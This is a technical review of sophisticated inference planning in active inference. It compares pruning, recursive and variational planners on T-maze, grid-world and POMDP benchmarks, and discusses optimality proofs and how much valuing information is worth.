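With five actions and 64 possible states, each move multiplies the number of paths through the tree by 5 × 64 = 320. A horizon of four therefore gives 320⁴, or about 10¹⁰, paths, and a horizon of six gives about 10¹⁵. Friston and colleagues report that their program usually evaluates several hundred paths, which takes a few hundred milliseconds on a personal computer.

The program stops following a branch when the probability of an action or its predicted outcome falls below 1/16. *Sophisticated Inference Planning*, part of the documentation for the open-source Python library pymdp, still gives 1/16 as the default for both. The library can also end the whole search early, once the agent is sure enough of its first move.

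The comparison with 10¹⁰ makes pruning look more powerful than it is. Those numbers come from an 8×8 maze in which the rat knows where it is and where each step leads. Each action has one possible destination, so there are only 5⁴ = 625 sequences of four moves. Most of the 10¹⁰ paths are impossible because they include jumps across the maze. Friston and colleagues do say that the number of paths searched stays small only when the agent has reasonably precise beliefs about its current state and about how states change. In a world with many plausible outcomes per move, a cut-off of 1/16 would have to remove many more paths.

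Pruning can also make the planner miss the later consequences of unlikely outcomes. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of leaving the rat in a trap that looks harmless at first but carries a penalty of 100 nats on the following move. The trap should add 5 nats to the action's expected free energy, more than enough to outweigh an ordinary reward. But 5% is below the pruning threshold of 1/16, so the planner never examines what follows and the action looks safe. The planner still counts a rare outcome's immediate penalty, because the one-move score averages over all outcomes. Pruning can hide rare opportunities too, and Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023) warn in *Sophisticated Learning* that it may make the agent miss preferred observations deeper in the tree.

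Cutting off unlikely actions creates a different problem. When the agent has two options, a gap of ln 15, or about 2.7 nats, lowers the probability of the worse one to 1/16. If the planner applies the cut-off to the immediate score, it discards a move that scores 3 nats worse now, even if that move would improve the next score by 10 nats. The planner can therefore accept a short-term loss for a later gain only when the loss is small.

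People may also prune their plans. In their 2020 synthesis, Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that humans stop considering a plan as soon as they encounter a large loss in it. They call this pruning biologically plausible but say it can only partly explain how animals plan far ahead, because it still leaves too many plans to consider.

### The original simulations

Friston and colleagues first gave their rat 32 trials in the T-maze. After the first few, the reward was always on the left. The rat always took the action it considered most likely, so each result comes from a single deterministic run.

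With a horizon of two, the rat visited the cue on every trial until it had learned where the reward was, and from trial 16 it went straight to the left arm. With a horizon of one, it also preferred the cue but gave a noticeable probability to staying at the centre, and it switched to the left arm earlier, at trial 10. The two-move rat switched later because it counts the reward that the cue helps to secure as part of the cue's value, so it needs more evidence before it stops checking. This made it more cautious than the task turned out to require.

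A third rat looked one move ahead and considered only costs, placing no value on information. It found the centre and the cue equally attractive, so it sometimes stayed put and learned nothing.

Planning deeper helped when the cue became mildly unpleasant, with a penalty of 1. The rat that planned two moves ahead still visited the cue, and switched to the left arm at trial 12. The rat that planned one move ahead stayed at the centre permanently, avoiding every punishment but never getting a reward.

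These comparisons change both the horizon and the method of planning, because the "unsophisticated" rat looks only one move ahead. Friston and colleagues also did not run a two-move rat that considered only costs, so we cannot tell from the T-maze results how much of the success comes from valuing information. The pymdp tutorial *Validating Sophisticated Inference (SI) Planning Algorithm using the T-Maze Task* separates horizon from method by giving both planners two moves, with pruning turned off. With a free cue, both rats visited it and then went to the correct arm. The recursive planner gave visiting the cue a probability of 98%, against 81% for the planner with fixed sequences. With the tutorial's settings, the best fixed sequence is again to visit the cue twice. The rat with fixed sequences still reaches the correct arm because it makes a new plan after reading the real cue.

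#### The 8×8 maze

The second set of simulations placed the rat in a grid of 64 squares, some of which gave a mild shock. The rat could move one step in any direction or stay still. A safe square carried a penalty of −1 and a shock a penalty of +1. The rat also preferred squares closer to a target at the centre.

In Friston and colleagues' first test, the rat knew where all the shocks were. With a horizon of one or three, it got stuck behind a barrier of shock squares near the target, because every way around it first led away from the target. With a horizon of four, it took the shortest path and reached the target within eight moves.

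This tests whether an agent looks far enough ahead and provides little evidence about planning over beliefs. The rat had nothing to learn, so its beliefs about the maze could not change. When an agent can predict every consequence with certainty, a fixed sequence of moves is as good as a plan that depends on later observations. A standard planner that could score all 625 sequences would have found the same route.

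In the second test, the rat didn't know where the shocks were and had no preferred location. It visited nearly every square in 64 moves because of the novelty term, which measures the information it could gain about its own model. Without that term, it returned to its starting square after the first move and stayed there.

The program approximates novelty, which for two possible outcomes comes to $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the rat's total count of observations for a square. The counts start at 1/64 for each outcome, so an unvisited square has a novelty of 16 nats, which falls to about 0.48 after one visit. One observation with two possible outcomes can never provide more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The exact values are about 0.67 before the first visit and 0.05 after it. With the approximation, the rat still prefers new squares, but its curiosity is far stronger relative to a shock, which has a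 penalty of 1.

The last test combined the two motives. The rat again preferred the target but did not know where the shocks were. It had five attempts of eight moves each and planned four moves ahead. It explored mainly the squares near its route, and after four attempts it had learned enough to follow the shortest safe path.

The rat updated its model after each real move, but not while searching the tree of possible moves. Hodson and colleagues identify this as a gap in sophisticated inference, and their algorithm also simulates how the model would change along each branch. Without this simulation, a plan that visits the same new square twice gets full credit for novelty both times, much as the standard planner counts the cue twice.

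### Beliefs about another agent's beliefs

Game theorists usually apply the idea of sophistication to several players, and Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) extend the planner to multiple agents in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*. Their agent keeps one set of beliefs about itself and the world, and another about the other agent's situation and what that agent believes about the world, so it can represent the other agent as mistaken.

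The tree search then alternates between the two. The planner predicts the other agent's likely actions from its supposed beliefs and goals, and scores its own actions against each possibility. It works out what each agent would observe, updates both sets of beliefs, and repeats this for the next move. Finally, it averages over the other agent's actions to choose its own.

Pitliya and colleagues tested this on two tasks in a 3×3 grid, comparing two ordinary sophisticated agents with a pair in which one agent had the new planner. In the first task, agents at opposite corners had to swap places. The two ordinary agents headed through the middle square, collided and got permanently stuck. The agent with the new planner expected the other to take the middle square and went around it. In the second task, both agents knew of one apple. The two ordinary agents went for it, and one got nothing. The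 agent with the new planner left that apple to the other agent and found another.

The ordinary agents in the first task were a weak comparison because they treated all of the other agent's valid moves as equally likely. An agent that expected the other to head for its goal might have avoided the collision without modelling the other's beliefs. The new planner also knew the other agent's goals in advance and could always see where it was. Pitliya and colleagues describe the tests as a proof of concept and call for statistical comparisons over many runs. They also note that computation grows exponentially with the number of agents.

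## How well the recursive planner performs, and why

Friston and colleagues changed recursion and planning depth together in their T-maze runs, so the results cannot show which change helped. A mathematical proof from 2023 and several experiments from 2026 give a better answer.

### Bellman optimality

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when an active inference agent collects as much reward as possible. Their standard is Bellman optimality. A rule for choosing actions is Bellman-optimal if no other rule has a higher expected total reward from any state the agent may reach. Backward induction finds such a rule. It starts with the last decision and picks the best action for every possible state. It then does the same for the decision before, taking the later choices as settled, and continues back to the present. Ernst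 Zermelo developed the method in 1913 to analyse chess.

An active inference agent has preferences instead of rewards, so Da Costa and colleagues convert each state's reward $R(s)$ into a preference:

$$C_\beta(s) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\beta R(s')}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers a well-rewarded state to a poorly rewarded one. If the agent can see its state and knows how actions change it, the expected free energy of a sequence of actions comes to

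$$G = -\beta\,E[R] - H + \text{constant}$$

where $E[R]$ is the expected total reward and $H$ is the entropy of the predicted states. As $\beta$ grows, reward counts for more and more, until $H$ only breaks ties. Among equally rewarding actions, the agent then picks the one that keeps the most options open.

In this limit, the standard scheme is Bellman-optimal when it plans one move ahead. The recursive scheme is Bellman-optimal over any finite horizon because its recursion becomes backward induction.

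A small example shows how fixed sequences can fail after the first move. An agent chooses between two doors. The first leads at random to room A or room B, and the agent will see which. The left button gives a reward of 1 in room A, the right button gives 1 in room B, and the wrong button gives nothing. The second door leads to a certain reward of 0.6. A planner that compares fixed sequences chooses the second door, because "first door, then left" and "first door, then right" are each worth only 0.5. The recursive planner plans to press the correct button in either room, so it values the first door at 1.

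If every action had a predictable result and the agent knew its state, the best fixed sequence of actions would also be optimal. Da Costa and colleagues expect the recursive planner to do far better than a fixed sequence on most reward tasks, but the theorem does not establish how often their performance differs, or by how much.

#### The conditions

The proof assumes a finite number of states, actions and moves. The agent must already know the rewards and the transition probabilities, so the result does not cover learning. It must also choose the best-scoring action and expect to keep doing so. If states are hidden, the agent's inference must be exact. The program that Friston and colleagues used does not meet all of these conditions, because it prunes the tree and can miss consequences that backward induction would count.

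The condition on preferences is the most restrictive. If $\beta$ were infinite, any action that might lead to a less-than-perfect outcome would have infinite risk, and the agent could not rank such actions. The theorem instead concerns the choices the agent settles on as $\beta$ increases. In any particular problem, a large finite $\beta$ is enough. When the agent can see its state, the entropy terms add up to at most $T\ln n$ nats over $T$ moves with $n$ states. If every suboptimal action yields at least $\delta$ less expected reward than the best one, any $\beta$ above $(T\ln n)/\delta$ guarantees the best choice.

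Agents with softer preferences can give up reward. Suppose one action always leads to a state worth 1, and another has an equal chance of leading to that state or to one worth 0. With $\beta = 1$, the certain reward scores −1 and the gamble scores −0.5 − 0.69 = −1.19. The agent prefers the lower score, so it gambles. It takes the certain reward only if $\beta$ exceeds 1.39.

The guarantee therefore applies where information gain serves only as a tie-breaker. It strongly supports the recursion, but not the idea that an agent should value information for its own sake.

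### The Reactivity Maze

The ordinary T-maze is often too easy to reveal a difference between the two planners. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) ran 200 episodes of a T-maze with a free cue. Both planners reached the reward every time, since the standard one can replan after reading the cue.

Nuijten and de Vries published a harder test in July 2026. Their Reactivity Maze is a ring of five places, plus a cue location and a "safe sink" that the agent can never leave. One of two places in the ring is the goal, and only the cue reveals which. When the agent leaves the cue, it lands at a random place in the ring. A move around the ring succeeds with probability $k/4$, where $k$ is a setting from 0 to 4, and otherwise drops the agent into the sink.

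The agent receives its reward at the end. With the knob at 4, the reward is 1 at the goal and −1 anywhere else in the ring. The reward is 0.33 at the sink, and −0.33 for ending elsewhere with a lower knob setting.

With the knob at 4, the best plan takes three moves: visit the cue, leave it, and step to the goal, which is always one move away. The last step has to depend on where the agent lands. If it is fixed in advance, it reaches the goal one time in five, and the plan's expected payoff is −0.6, worse than the average of 0 from guessing without the cue. If the last step can depend on where the agent lands, visiting the cue first is worth 1.

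Nuijten and de Vries ran every method for 100 episodes, planning three moves ahead and replanning after each real move. Besides the two familiar planners, they tested a variational method that represents all possible futures in one joint probability distribution over states, observations and actions, instead of searching a tree. It adjusts that distribution by gradient descent to lower a free energy, which includes extra terms that reward information. The resulting distribution gives the probability of each later action, given the state the agent reaches.

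| Method | Values information | Later actions can depend on states | Best outcome | Visited cue | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated inference | yes | yes | 95% | 100% | 0.93 |
| Standard scheme | yes | no | 12% | 55% | 0.07 |
| Variational | yes | yes | 98% | 100% | 0.97 |
| Variational, actions independent of states | yes | no | 1% | 100% | −0.06 |
| Variational, reward only | no | yes | 44% | 0% | −0.12 |
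| Variational, reward only, uncorrected | no | yes | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |

The correction in the fifth row stops the planner from treating chance events as if it could control them. Without this correction, the agent ended in the sink every time.

Nuijten and de Vries conclude that sophisticated inference succeeds because it combines closed-loop planning with information seeking. The main comparison supports their view that this combination does not require tree search, because the methods compared compute their plans in entirely different ways, yet their results of 95% and 98% are too close to distinguish with 100 episodes. Nuijten and de Vries do not claim that tree search is always unnecessary, or that their alternative needs less computation.

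The 1% is harder to interpret. Nuijten and de Vries stopped actions from depending on states by making the two statistically independent in the planner's forecast, but this also stopped the predicted states from depending on the agent's actions. An ordinary open-loop planner predicts the effects of its actions, so the standard scheme is the fairer comparison.

The standard scheme's 12% may not be stable, however. In a nearly identical maze, Nuijten and colleagues had earlier found that it scored 61% over 200 episodes, against 94% for sophisticated inference and 100% for the variational method. The earlier maze had a slightly larger penalty for visiting the cue, which should have made the task harder for the standard scheme. The recursive planner beat the standard scheme both times, but the size of its lead must depend on something other than the penalty, such as the planners' settings.

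The evidence that information seeking is necessary is weaker still. Neither reward-only version ever visited the cue, but neither was planning over beliefs. In their plans, later actions could depend on the goal's location even if the agent had not visited the cue, so a visit seemed pointless. A planner that tracks its future beliefs would visit the cue for the reward alone, because only the cue reveals the goal's location, and knowing it raises the best expected reward from 0.33 to 1.

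### How much is information worth?

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, July 2026) provides the missing comparison, a recursive search over beliefs with the value of information switched off. A ρ-POMDP is a POMDP in which the agent earns an extra reward that depends on its beliefs, such as a reward for becoming less uncertain.

Cooper and Velasquez study observe-then-commit problems, where the agent can look as often as it likes, at a price, before making one final choice. Let $b$ be its belief, $c$ the cost of a look and $I(b)$ the expected information gain. The value of looking is

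$$V(\text{look}, b) = -c + w\,I(b) + E_o\big[\max_a V(a, b_o)\big]$$

and the value of committing is its expected reward. Cooper and Velasquez prove that sophisticated inference makes the same choices as this reward planner with $w = 1$. The proof reverses the sign of the expected free energy, which turns a cost to minimise into a value to maximise, and the two recursions then match term by term. It requires that looking leaves the hidden state unchanged, that the agent does not discount future rewards, and that it always takes the best-scoring action. They extend the result to agents that also move around, as long as moving does not change the hidden state either.

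With $w = 0$, the same search plans for reward alone. The table compares the two versions at equal horizons. In Tiger, the agent listens to find out which of two doors is safe. In Diagnosis, it chooses between tests to identify which of four conditions is present. In Bandit, it inspects four slot-machine arms to find the best one. The Testbed has two states and mild, symmetrical payoffs.

| Task | Reward only: success (reward) | With information gain: success (reward) |
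|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 99.5% (5.15) | 99.5% (5.23) |
| Diagnosis | 89.2% (−2.37) | 97.1% (−1.50) |
| Bandit | 69.6% (5.65) | 87.3% (6.27) |
| Tileworld, 6×6 | 73.7% (−21.47) | 72.8% (−21.13) |
| Testbed | 90.5% (0.49) | 97.1% (0.39) |

The largest improvement was on an 8×8 version of Tileworld, a grid with one hidden target. The planner with information gain found the target in 66.5% of episodes, compared with 2.5% for the reward-only planner.

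The payoffs explain why the gap opens so suddenly. Each scan reduces the reward by 1 and indicates, with 80% accuracy, which half of the grid holds the target. Collecting the right tile adds 10 and collecting a wrong one subtracts 50. With 64 tiles, two scans raise the expected payoff of collecting by about 1.5 but subtract 2, so a reward-only planner that looks two scans ahead picks a tile without scanning. With 36 tiles, two scans raise it by 2.6, so scanning is worthwhile. Four scans would be worthwhile even with 64 tiles, since they would raise it by 5.2 and subtract 4. A reward-only planner with a longer horizon would therefore start scanning, which means that valuing information makes up for not looking far enough ahead.

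The Testbed shows the opposite effect. A wrong answer there reduces the reward by only 1, and each look reduces it by 0.1. The planner with information gain looked 5.6 times on average, compared with 3.2 for the reward-only planner. It was right more often but received less reward, because the extra looks lost more than the added accuracy gained.

#### Is the weight really fixed?

Cooper and Velasquez say that active inference removes the need to tune the exploration weight, since reward and information come in the same unit, nats. But rewards arrive in whatever unit the designer chose. If every reward and cost is multiplied by $\lambda$, the agent maximises

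$$\lambda R + I = \lambda\Big(R + \frac{I}{\lambda}\Big)$$

and behaves as if the weight were $1/\lambda$. Their own results show how much this can matter. Dividing all of Bandit's payoffs by 100 would turn the agent with weight 1 into one with weight 100. In their comparison of weights, that change lowers the mean reward from 6.38 to 3.65, measured in the original units.

They use each task's rewards unchanged, which they say avoids hidden tuning. In the notation of Da Costa and colleagues, the weight on information relative to reward is $1/\beta$, and leaving the rewards unchanged sets $\beta = 1$. The optimality theorem covers the limit where this weight approaches zero. A weight of 1 has a definite meaning if the designer specifies preferences as log-probabilities, such as the four-nat difference between the rat's reward and its punishment, but someone still has to choose those numbers.

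A weight of 1 worked well on the main benchmarks. Cooper and Velasquez report which weight earned the most reward on five tasks, and it was 0.5 or 1 on each. The tuned weights that a weight of 1 beat, between 20 and 100, were those that maximised success, so comparing reward put them at a disadvantage. On the 8×8 Tileworld, a weight of 100 raised success to 98% but led to much more scanning.

The planner performed less reliably on random problems than on chosen benchmarks. Cooper and Velasquez generated 100 random two-state problems and counted weight 1 as near-optimal if its reward was within 5% of the best available, or within 0.5 if that was larger. It was near-optimal in 9% of problems with a horizon of one, 22% with a horizon of two and 32% with a horizon of three.

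The planner's advantage on Diagnosis disappeared with discounting. When the agent valued each later step 10% less than the one before, its success rate was 86.4%, compared with 88.0% for planning on reward alone.

### Cheaper ways to plan

The full tree grows exponentially with the horizon. Cooper and Velasquez could search only two or three moves deep in tasks with more than three kinds of observation to choose from. On the largest version of RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot checks rocks before collecting them, they could search only two moves deep. At that depth, the planners with and without information gain earned the same reward, 13.64.

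The variational method avoids the tree, but it must store the joint distribution compactly. For a T-maze with five locations and four moves, a complete table has 180,256 entries. Splitting the distribution into one set of factors per time step makes its size grow in proportion to the horizon. With this change, Nuijten and colleagues planned 20 moves ahead in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must find a key and unlock a door while seeing only the squares around it. The standard and recursive planners in the pymdp library could not run on this task because they have to list every state and observation. The variational agent succeeded in 89% of episodes. It did equally well without the terms that reward information, since it came across the key and the door as it moved around.

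Da Costa co-wrote two alternatives that also score futures step by step but organise the computation differently. Branching Time Active Inference, by Champion, Da Costa and colleagues, grows the tree gradually. It borrows from Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly selects a promising branch, extends it and uses the result to revise the scores of earlier moves. The agent can focus a fixed amount of computation on the branches that matter most, though if that amount is small, it may leave a good branch unexplored.

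Cooper and Velasquez's results illustrate how much selective search can help, although they used their own version of it. On the 6×6 Tileworld, their search had a 96% success rate and a reward of −19.04 with 50 simulations per decision. An exhaustive search with a horizon of two had a 75% success rate and a reward of −20.11.

The other alternative, by Paul, Sajid and colleagues, uses dynamic programming. It works backwards from the horizon and stores each score so that the agent computes it only once. With 64 states and five actions, each step back requires 320 scores, so a horizon of four needs 1,280, compared with about 10¹⁰ paths in the full tree. Doubling the horizon doubles the number of scores but squares the number of paths.

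The planner can store one score per state because the best score from a given state is the same however the agent got there. Reusing scores is harder when states are hidden. Two rats on the same square can have different beliefs about the reward if only one has read the cue, but a table with one entry per square would give them the same score. Storing a separate entry for every belief the rat might reach would preserve the difference, but the number of those beliefs can grow exponentially with the planning horizon.
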